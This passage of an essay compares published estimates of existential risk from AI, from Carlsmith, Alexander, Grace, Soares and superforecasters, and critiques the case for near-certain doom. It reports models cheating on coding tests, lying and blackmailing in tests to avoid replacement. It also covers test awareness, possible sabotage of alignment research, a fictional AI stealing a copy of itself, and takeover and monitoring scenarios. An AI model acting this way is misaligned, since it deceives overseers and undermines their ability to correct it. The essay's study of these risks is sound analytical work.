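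That is close to the 18% from her talk, but in the talk she assumed that abundant AI labour would arrive, while in the interview she gave the tools only an even chance of arriving by 2040. Without that first step, her other three answers multiply to about 32%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 18%. She therefore reached noticeably different levels of risk when she divided the problem differently.

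### Alexander's point of no return

Alexander published his estimates in *My AI Opinions* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 11 June 2026. His model has very few steps, largely because he defines the point of no return as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. The AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer organise to change course. With this definition, he needs to estimate what the AI would want but not who would win a conflict.

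Given the effort that companies now put into safety, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs past this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. The AIs might be partly misaligned, for example, or they might faithfully serve a regime with abhorrent values. He also includes a nuclear war or a deadly engineered disease on the way to superintelligence. The 30% applies only to the 80% of cases that escape the first outcome:

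0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.20 + 0.24 = 44%

Alexander calls the 20% his p(doom), but his answers imply about a 44% chance of existential catastrophe when the other permanent losses are included. He never states this total. Christiano's list had a similar gap between the probability of AI takeover and that of all irreversible damage to humanity's future.

The 30% depends partly on how bad a dictatorship would be, so someone with a darker view of dictators than Alexander's would choose a higher number. He doubts that a company's chief executive could secretly make an AI loyal to himself, because alignment and security staff would have to join the conspiracy. He compares such a plot to a hospital chief executive getting doctors to kill his political enemies and pass the deaths off as medical errors. He worries more about a government coup, but thinks most people would probably be fine even then,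 since a secure dictator in a world of abundance would have little reason to be cruel.

### What the 44% assumes

Alexander's figures are conditional on AI reaching the point of no return and on companies continuing to take safety about as seriously as they do now. He includes nuclear war, though a war that ended AI development would strictly fall outside the first condition. The figures also have no deadline.

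His timelines make a rough conversion possible. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and a 50% chance that the point of no return will follow within ten years of such AI. If the two are independent, AI has at least a 25% chance of passing the point by 2044:

0.25 × 0.44 = 11%

That is the probability that AI passes the point by 2044 and that one of the permanent losses he describes eventually follows. It is a minimum on his assumptions, because AI that arrived after 2034 could still pass the point by 2044 if it moved faster. But his timelines assume no nuclear war or international pause, and allowing for either would lower the figure.

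The assumption about safety effort makes an even bigger difference. If companies did only what normal commercial incentives encourage, Alexander thinks the chance that the first AIs past the point want to eliminate humanity would be 50%. Leaving his 30% for other losses unchanged, the total becomes:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 65%

By his estimates, the safety work that companies do beyond ordinary commercial caution removes three-fifths of the risk of elimination. His main hope is that huge numbers of AI systems no smarter than the best human researchers can solve alignment before the point of no return. He thinks that having a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, rather than a mediocre team that has to rush, would lower p(doom) by about 20 percentage points.

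Christiano estimated that prevention efforts would reduce takeover risk by a similar amount, but found "no effort" hard to define. Alexander avoided that problem by including in his worse case the caution companies would ordinarily take for commercial reasons.

Multiplication can also mislead when it treats related events as independent. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development before the point of no return. If a pause removed all the danger, his 20% p(doom) would fall to 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%. He rejects this reduction because pauses are more likely in worlds where AI develops slowly and gives clear warnings, and those worlds are safer anyway. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, perhaps for a long time. He therefore puts his p(doom) a few points above 20% if there is no pause and a few points below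 20% after accounting for the chance of one, and rounds both to 20%.

A long pause would have its own dangers. For a 30-year pause, he guesses a 5% chance that humanity destroys itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. The total is nearly 15%, not far below his p(doom) from AI, but he still thinks a pause would probably be worth it.

### Comparing the models

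| Model | Result | What it assumes | What it makes easy to see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six premises | 5% in 2021, more than 10% in 2022 | Catastrophe happens by 2070; allows for the chance that nobody builds the systems | Where people could still prevent or contain a failure | Misuse by people, and misalignment without power-seeking |
| Cognitive labour | 18%, and 19% for doom overall | AI labour becomes abundant; no deadline | Control of AI tools, and rivalry among AI agents | When and how a takeover happens |
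| Point of no return | 20% for elimination, 44% with other permanent losses | AI passes the point; companies keep up current safety work; no deadline | The effect of safety work, and losses short of extinction | How AI gets into a position to win |

Carlsmith's original 5% is a quarter of Alexander's 20%, but Carlsmith's number is reduced by the chance that nobody builds the dangerous kind of system. His first two premises are that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong incentives to build them. If both are assumed true, the probabilities of the other four multiply to about 10%. If his credences in the first two had not changed by 2022, his revised total of more than 10% would imply more than 19% on the same assumption. That would remove most of the apparent disagreement, although Carlsmith was estimating the chance of disempowerment and Alexander the chance of elimination.

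A reader can also use estimates from one model to adjust another. Someone who shares Alexander's 75% chance by 2045 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would probably want to raise Carlsmith's 65% for 2070. Raising it to 90% would bring Carlsmith's product to about 7%. This adjustment is rough because the definitions differ, but it changes only one number in his argument. Adding Alexander's 30% for other permanent losses would be riskier, because those losses include wars and dictatorships that could happen without APS systems, and some of them overlap with the disempowerment that Carlsmith has already counted.

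All three also have to decide whether survival so far counts as success. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that Carlsmith's report asks how likely people are to avoid a catastrophe, when they need to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thought this framing might make estimates too low. Carlsmith's calculation would count a world as a success if it kept its misaligned systems under control until 2070 and lost to them in 2071.

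Grace considered a similar objection to her own model, that agents with bad goals might win later even if they had too little labour to win at first. She thought this was a reasonable concern, but she didn't want to call a situation an existential risk just because nobody could explain how humanity would definitely be safe forever, since that is true of most situations. She preferred to count those in which people seemed likely to die or lose everything soon. Alexander doesn't treat delay itself as reducing the risk, which is one reason a 40% chance of a pause barely changes his estimate.

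## Checking the arithmetic of combined steps

A forecaster who never goes above 80% on any step will give a three-step argument at most a 51% chance (0.8³) and a ten-step argument at most 11% (0.8¹⁰). These ceilings depend only on the number of steps, so they apply even to an argument whose conclusion turns out to be true.

| Highest credence the forecaster allows | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
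|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

The chain rule is a theorem, but people can put the wrong numbers into it or overlook other ways the outcome could happen. Either mistake can produce a badly wrong total, even when each credence looks reasonable.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to the habit of listing the stages an outcome must pass through, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying them into a small number. His main example in *Multiple stage fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most a 2% chance overall.

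By the following March Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver may have been right in August that Trump was unlikely to get far. His mistake was probably to keep the last two stages at 50% each even if Trump had passed the first four. Using the markets' 75% for the last two stages together, and 50% for each of the first four, gives 4.7%, three times the original product.

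*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that people forget to assume the earlier stages have happened, or assume it without changing their minds as much as they would if they saw it happen. He says they also overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They favour middling probabilities too, so a longer list of stages produces a lower answer, which gives a motivated sceptic a reason to lengthen it. He concluded that nobody should use the method.

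The blogger who wrote that post disagreed. Yudkowsky had criticized the blogger, among others, for an estimate of whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, but the blogger had made every step conditional on the earlier ones. The blogger also pointed out that businesses often predict sales by estimating what share of customers will get through each step to a purchase. According to the post, these predictions do much better than a single guess at the overall rate. But a business can count its customers at every step, and nobody can do that for AI catastrophes, so the example supports breaking the problem into steps more than it supports trusting the resulting number.

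### Soares's charge against Carlsmith

Soares wrote *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* as one of the reviews of Carlsmith's report that Open Philanthropy commissioned. He argued that people who want to look reasonably uncertain put each step near 50%, which pushes the answer for an argument with n steps towards 1 in 2ⁿ. This would be 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the shorter version with three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is between these, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the argument's format.

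Soares's own estimate was lower when he answered more questions. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the difference of eight percentage points as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either, and said his real probability of catastrophe was higher than either figure.

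Carlsmith's total stayed at about 5% when he cut his six premises to three. If the long list had been lowering his estimate, the shorter one should have raised it. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, because he knew his original answer when he chose the new credences.

Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many things to happen. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Merging those events into one step would only hide how unlikely the prediction is. He thought the case for doom also needs at least three separate claims: that advanced AI arrives by 2070, that aligning it is a non-trivial problem, and that people fail to solve it and die. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. In a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he accepted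 that multiple-stage errors were a concern but didn't think the solution was to stop dividing claims into parts.

One practical check is to ask forecasters for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. The superforecasters' answers for the six steps multiplied to 0.2%, but their direct estimate was 1%. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people do) by 2070 and, if it did arrive by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Those two answers multiply to 2.4%, twelve times the lowest figure. The later deadline and the different definition probably explain some of the gap, but a reader who saw only the product of the six steps would have the lowest of the three figures.

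### Steps that share a cause

Suppose that half of possible worlds are hard and half are easy, and nobody can tell which kind we live in. In a hard world each of three steps towards catastrophe is 90% likely, and in an easy world each is 10% likely. Every step is then 50% likely on average, and a forecaster might multiply those averages:

multiplying the averages: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

averaging the two worlds: (0.9³ + 0.1³) ÷ 2 = (0.729 + 0.001) ÷ 2 = 36.5%

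The true figure is 36.5%. The first method is wrong because the steps have a common cause, so each one that happens makes the next more likely. Once the first step has happened, the world is nine times as likely to be hard as easy, and the chance of the second step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Once the second has happened too, the odds that the world is hard are 81 to 1 and the chance of the third step is 89%. The chain rule then gives the right answer:

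0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36.5%

Soares expects the risk from AI to behave like this. He argues that if the first two stages of someone's prediction come true, that person probably understood something important, and the later stages should be given very high probabilities. Carlsmith agreed, and suggested some possible common causes, such as a fast and concentrated jump in AI capabilities, general human incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he saw no real connection between how easy alignment is and how soon AI arrives. Learning that AI will arrive early should therefore raise a person's estimate of how hard alignment is mainly because some of the same thinkers predicted both.

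The link that matters most to Carlsmith's total is between his fourth premise, that AI systems do over a trillion dollars of damage, and his fifth, that they go on to disempower almost everyone. Soares thinks few AI systems could do the first but not the second. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and wrote that he had been thinking about revising the fifth premise to reflect a stronger link. Doubling that premise's probability from 40% to 80%, with no other change, would raise his total from 5% to 10%. He later raised his total by about that much, though he may have had other reasons.

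A link can also lower the later probability, if the damage frightens people into acting. Soares expected them to waste any such warning. He pointed out that a pandemic costing about $10 trillion did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed to the backlash against nuclear power after much smaller disasters. He thought that if an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, governments might ban AI research and threaten to bomb each other's computing clusters. Soares accepted that this might change things, but doubted that an AI system would be able to do that much harm but no more.

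### Routes outside the chain

A chain of premises covers only the catastrophes in which every premise is true, so its product is a lower bound. The full sum is:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(some premise false) × P(catastrophe, given that some premise is false)

Carlsmith allows one or two percentage points for other routes to disaster, which implies a risk of only about 1–2% in the 95% of worlds where at least one of his premises fails. If the risk in those worlds were 10%, his total would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that even with the allowance, he was claiming over 90% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070, which seemed far too high to the commenter.

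Soares suspected that more of the risk lay outside the premises. For instance, somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it never looked attractive. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up close to half of the total risk, since almost any story of an AI takeover includes enormous damage and a complete loss of human control.

Their larger disagreement is about which outcome needs more things to happen. Carlsmith's framing is conjunctive: catastrophe requires every step, so people survive if any one of them fails. Soares thinks survival is closer to being the conjunctive outcome. Ruin is then disjunctive, meaning that many separate failures could each bring it about. To show what such an argument looks like, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%), and a research culture that takes alignment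 seriously and competently (60%):

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5% chance of survival, or 77.5% chance of doom

He stressed that these were not his real numbers. They are as moderate as the credences that produce a low risk in Carlsmith's model, but here they produce a high one.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three requirements. For example, a mediocre research community could solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity still had an even chance of surviving when at least one requirement was missing, its overall chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5, or 61%, and the chance of doom would halve to 39%. Multiplying the probabilities of a list of requirements for survival therefore gives a lower bound on the chance of survival, just as Carlsmith's product gives a lower bound on the chance of catastrophe.

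*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how lists of routes can mislead in the opposite direction. Twenty independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a combined probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Adding the percentages would give 100%, but this wrongly assumes that no two routes can occur together. Someone who slightly overestimates the chance of each route and keeps thinking of new ones can make almost any disaster look likely.

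### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They begin with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and look for the ways it could be wrong. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) calls this a reversal of the usual debate, which takes survival for granted and asks what might end it. They describe four survival stories:

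- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story works as a safeguard, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If the safeguards fail independently, the totals are:

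60% chance of failure each: 0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

90% chance of failure each: 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Raising each of the four estimates by half multiplies the total by about five. A person can think that every safeguard will probably fail and still expect humanity to survive. High confidence in a single safeguard can also keep the total risk low. If three fail 90% of the time but the fourth fails only 10% of the time, the risk is about 7%. The probability of doom is still a product, as in Carlsmith's model, so the reversal does not by itself favour pessimists, though it does require optimists to name the safeguard they are relying on.

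Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines what happens when the safeguards depend on each other. If four safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the risk that all fail is 6.25%. But aligned AI may be the best tool for overseeing other AI, and it is unavailable if alignment has failed. If half of the promising oversight methods need aligned AI, oversight's chance of success then falls from 50% to 25%, and the overall risk rises to 9.4%. Grossi also treats a ban on powerful AI as a crude form of oversight, which raises the risk to 10.4%. These estimates assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely, a principle he admits is controversial.

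Trying one safeguard might also weaken another. In a scenario Grossi describes, a frightening incident leads to a ban and research loses its funding, but powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. The chance that a ban fails does not capture this, because attempting the ban also changes the odds of everything that follows.

He also considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. One extra safeguard with an even chance of working halves the 6.25% to about 3%, and four reduce it to 0.4%. Nobody knows how many such safeguards there are, so he doubts that any number for them is justified. An optimist who keeps adding safeguards makes the same error as the motivated sceptic who keeps adding stages.

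Counting rival AI systems as separate safeguards overstates the protection they give if they can all fail for the same reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of the commissioned reviewers, found it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way instead of keeping each other in check. In replies printed in Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Carlsmith points to an obvious common cause, whether anyone has worked out how to align such systems at all. If ten systems each have a 50% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten are misaligned is about 0.1% if the cases are independent, but 50% if the same missing piece of knowledge decides them all.

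### Ranges in place of single numbers

People are often unsure what probability to give a step. In his 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates argued that taking this uncertainty seriously makes a low-risk world more likely than people had thought. Bates, who also posted the essay under the name Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if AGI is built.

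Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. They gave a probability for each of a series of steps modelled on Carlsmith's, assuming that AGI gets built. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around one in twenty was 50% or more. He used their geometric mean, 1.6%, as his headline estimate.

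The low results are so common because a high probability for one step cannot make up for a very low one for another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain does not change the product.

Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* questioned whether a geometric mean over possible worlds is a probability in any useful sense. In the hard and easy worlds described earlier, the risks are 72.9% and 0.1%, and their geometric mean is √(0.729 × 0.001), or 2.7%. But someone who has no idea which world they live in faces a 36.5% risk, the simple average, and would lose a lot of money by betting at 2.7%. One commenter defended geometric averaging as a default for pooling the opinions of equally good forecasters, but that is a different task. Bates allowed that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and the simple average of his simulations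 stayed close to the Future Fund's figure. His result therefore describes how the risk may be spread across possible worlds, and gives little reason to lower the overall probability.

His method also draws each step's answer from a random respondent, which removes any correlation between one person's answers. Suppose half of the respondents say 90% to each of three steps and the other half say 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers and then averaging the results gives 36.5%, but drawing each answer from a random respondent gives an average of 12.5%. When Bates asked his respondents directly for the overall risk, they gave 23.2% on average, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Correlated answers would produce a gap in that direction, though respondents may also have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the steps left out. Bates cautioned that his conclusion holds only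 if catastrophe requires every step on the list.

### Where the reviewers disagree

Soares and the superforecasters answered questions about the same six premises, so readers can compare their answers step by step. The last column shows Soares's credence divided by the superforecasters'.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous kind of AI feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% | 1.1 |
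| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% | 1.6 |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |
| Almost all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% | about 330 |

The products differ by a factor of more than 100. The first three premises contribute little to that gap, since their ratios multiply to less than 2. The premise about disempowerment contributes a factor of 19, more than the other five combined. Using the superforecasters' own overall figure of 1% instead of their product reduces the gap to a factor of about 70.

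Others also disagree about this step. In Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that a misaligned AI already able to do great damage would go on to disempower humanity, while the average for all respondents was 57%. He found no other large difference between the two groups. Aschenbrenner also thought a misaligned system would be much easier to correct than Carlsmith's report assumed. He said governments could intercept computer chip shipments or fire missiles at data centres, and noted that powerful countries and companies with bad aims already hold each other back.

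Carlsmith answered that AI systems might restrain each other and still leave people powerless. He compared this to chimpanzees, which have no say in what humans do with the world even though no single human rules it. Aschenbrenner assumes that people and the tools they control will stay competitive with misaligned systems, and Carlsmith asked why.

The table doesn't show whether 5% or 95% is the better estimate. Soares has in mind a system that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, and on that assumption 95% is unsurprising. Aschenbrenner pictures a world already full of other advanced AI, where armies and governments can still act. The table also locates their disagreement only approximately. Soares warned that he had been using his own idea of a dangerous AI system, which is more frightening than the one Carlsmith defined, so part of the difference on the fifth premise may be about what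 kind of system people will build.

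## Testing the estimate against the case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Kraus (2025) calls such confidence premature in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal and security site Lawfare. Someone who puts the risk at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 1,800 to reach Yudkowsky's 99.5% (odds of 199 to 1), and a ratio of 81 to reach 90%.

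*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to supply that evidence. It claims that if any group builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, everyone on Earth will die. It doesn't say when this will happen, and its warning is not about today's systems.

### The argument

AI companies build a model by starting with billions of numbers and letting an automatic procedure adjust them for months until the outputs score well. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will do in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted" and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

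When they say the chess program Stockfish wants to win, they mean only that it defends its pieces and sets traps because doing so wins games. They expect that training a system to succeed at difficult tasks will give it wants of this kind. But training only checks behaviour, and many different wants can produce the same behaviour. In the book's online supplement, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It may have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and nobody could tell which from watching it paint. If it became much smarter, it might get what it likes in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

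People who argue that doom is nearly certain use evolution as their main example. Evolution favoured traits that helped people leave descendants, including a taste for sugar and fat and an enjoyment of sex. Once people were clever enough, they invented ice cream and contraception, which let them satisfy those desires without leaving more descendants.

Almost none of the aims that an AI could acquire this way would be compatible with human survival. Whatever its aim, the AI would have reason to get rid of humans even if it didn't hate them, because they are using resources it could use and might switch it off.

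Yudkowsky and Soares have no doubt that the AI would win the resulting conflict. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, and an AI could copy itself in minutes and discover technology that nobody has imagined. They compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They illustrate the threat with a three-chapter story about Sable, an AI that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants.

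Nobody would get a second attempt. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page of the supplement, contrasts this with Apollo 1, the spacecraft whose cabin caught fire in 1967, killing three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood the craft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, and six of the seven Apollo missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded. A superintelligence that went wrong would leave nobody to hold an inquiry. When people try to align the first system that could kill everyone, they will have tested their methods only on systems that couldn't. The page adds that AI companies are much further from understanding their failures than NASA was. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened.

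### Whether training already gives acceptable values

The first link relies heavily on the comparison with evolution. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and add clever test cases. Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and puts the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, adds that evolution selected organisms for having descendants, not for caring about having them. Developers, by contrast, are deliberately trying to give AI friendly motives and can train it in many different situations.

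Christiano has suggested selective breeding as another comparison, since breeders choose the temperament they want. One reader complained that the book's online material did not answer this. The relevant page, *Resources for Chapter 4*, lists the difference between AI training and natural selection among the questions it skips because the chapter covers them implicitly.

Current models provide more direct evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger compares what Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and had thought for longer with what a median human would want under the same conditions. He thinks the choice between them would be pretty close. Such values would be very different from the "strange alien purposes" that Yudkowsky and Soares predict, although Hubinger still expects the hard part of alignment to come later.

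Jan Leike, another of Anthropic's alignment leads, was getting nervous in early 2025. Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on coding tests and lied, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about it, but thought it had not aged well by the time he wrote *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. Anthropic tests a model by having a second AI try to provoke bad behaviour while a third judges the result. On this measure, which Leike calls very imperfect but the best available, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025. Fairly simple additions to the training reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to roughly zero.

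The models might have behaved well only because they recognised the tests. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that was making its November model more aware of being tested. The resulting model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned, so Leike thinks test awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He doesn't claim to know whether the same is true at other companies.

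The authors' main reply is that good behaviour in weak systems doesn't show what a superintelligence would do. Leike partly agrees. Like Hubinger, he thinks the work is still "on easy mode" while people can follow what models do. Once they can't, he expects it to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that more capable models have been better aligned so far, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

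Adelstein gives today's methods a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment even in a superintelligence. He argues that if training naturally led to plans for takeover, models would already be writing about takeover in their reasoning, because they aren't capable enough to hide it. That argument has looked weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though a break-in is far less serious than a plan to overthrow humanity. Models' behavior so far is a good reason to reject a near-zero chance that they will have acceptable values, but it is much weaker support for a chance as high as 70%.

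### Aiming at a small target

Another argument for expecting AI to have bad values is that there are vastly more possible sets of values than human ones, so a new kind of mind will almost certainly have values that people would find terrible. Grace replied in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that the number of possibilities would settle the matter only if developers picked values at random. They are aiming for particular values, so the important questions are how far they miss and how close they need to get. Human values also cover a range, since people would probably still disagree after a great deal of reflection. If an AI's values fell within that range, letting it decide the future might be no worse than letting another person decide.

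Yudkowsky has long argued that human value is fragile, so an AI whose values nearly match ours could still cause a disaster. If an otherwise perfect description of human values left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be a single wonderful moment repeated for ever. Grace replies that this only shows what happens when a whole component is missing. A face without a nose doesn't look human either, but AI systems that learn to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. They make smaller errors, and the boredom example is little evidence of how harmful smaller errors in an AI's values would be.

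Her comparison doesn't fully answer the argument, because generating a face only requires a system to know what faces look like. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that a superintelligence would know what people value and still doubt that it would care. Alexander gives one reason for hope in *My AI Opinions*. Researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it behave worse in many others. He takes this as a sign that models represent "good by human standards" as something fairly unified, so training some parts of it might instill the rest too.

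Grace also complains that people treat any force pushing towards disaster, however weak, as if it were arbitrarily strong. Companies have some incentive to build AI that pursues goals, for instance, but as her wedding planner example showed, customers want only a limited amount of that behaviour. Similarly, even if nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to take over the world, that reason has to outweigh everything pushing the other way, including training that punishes attempts to gain power.

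Proponents of near-certain doom could answer that taking over would be so easy for a superintelligence that even a weak reason would be enough. But if so little effort is needed, a weak concern for people might also be enough to make it spare them, as Greenblatt argues.

### Whether AI can solve the problem first

Leike thinks people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They could build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, make sure they can trust it, and let it work out how to align a superintelligence. Because the model would be about as capable as its supervisors, they could follow what it was doing.

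Alexander places his main hope in the same idea, since companies could run millions of copies of such a model for the equivalent of centuries of work. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a smaller version, in which 10,000 copies of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year.

Some of this work had already begun by January 2026. Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Leike's team, running standard experiments mostly by itself and reading most of the transcripts. AI tools were a real gain, but they were a long way from replacing the researchers. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep them.

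Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan. They write that an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They think a human-level AI couldn't solve it, and that an honest one would admit this. They accept that AI could help people see what is going on inside models, but point out that seeing a problem doesn't fix it. They also think people can't tell which proposed solutions are right.

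If they are right about that last point, extra researchers could make things worse by producing convincing mistakes faster than anyone can catch them. Leike's team spent much of 2025 trying to find better ways to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. He hopes to avoid some of the difficulty by focusing on alignment problems where people can measure success. A commenter under his post objected that research requires judgement at every stage, including when deciding which patterns in the data seem worth reporting. Human scientists can catch each other's errors because different groups make different ones, but copies of a single model may all make the same mistake.

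A misaligned model might also do bad research on purpose. Alexander thinks this would be harder than it sounds, because to pass its aims on to its successor, the model would have to do real alignment research in secret while showing people convincing fakes. That would give people more chances to notice.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing so. People would have to learn how to judge research that they can't check by experiment or formal proof. They would also have to stop models from sabotaging the research, or get good work out of them anyway, and provide enough time, staff and computing power. He would start with research that people can test, and use the results to make it safer to automate the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to think this could fail. But their near-certain conclusion requires it to fail almost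 every time, and they haven't shown that the first AI good enough to help would already be too dangerous to use.

### Whether a superhuman system would win

Understanding AI argues that the book's opening chapters undermine its later ones. The book's authors say people can't control the AI systems they grow because some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever. But their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. If living things, wars and elections are also that hard to predict, even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which take time and often fail. The authors reply that it could learn much more from existing data, use simulations, and make its first experiments build faster laboratories.

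The review's other objection, that intelligence alone doesn't bring power, rests partly on history. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but political leaders stayed in charge because they controlled the resources needed to turn the scientists' ideas into weapons and military intelligence. In chess, a person facing a stronger program can run a copy of it and play whatever it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. The review therefore asks whether the best AI would be much smarter than humans advised by the second-best.

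Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to steer any of these systems, which might cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. This reply works only if alignment has failed almost everywhere, so their confidence that AIs would win depends on their confidence that AIs would have the wrong values. Kraus suggests that alignment may only need to be good enough to prevent widespread collusion. He also thinks that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories could have stopped Sable at several points, and that cheap models could monitor more powerful ones for signs of malice. These defences seem most useful against a system only somewhat smarter than people, and much less useful if the first misaligned system is smarter than all of humanity combined.

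### Whether there is only one attempt

Kraus doesn't see why the authors expect a clean break between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is too strong to stop. If abilities rise in small steps, people could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk magazine, Collier found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She later conceded that she had overstated how explosive their scenario needs to be, but she still thinks it requires a fairly radical jump between earlier systems and the first AGI. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* similarly argues that the authors have tried to broaden their argument but still seem to picture a sudden takeoff.

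The authors reply that even a small step could take AI from being unable to kill everyone to being able to. The difference matters because a system might behave well only while it has no chance of winning. They say that trusting earlier alignment methods at that point would be like expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth. This is a good reason to expect surprises. But as Adelstein notes, space probes often work, and a small increase in ability should usually leave fewer surprises than a large one.

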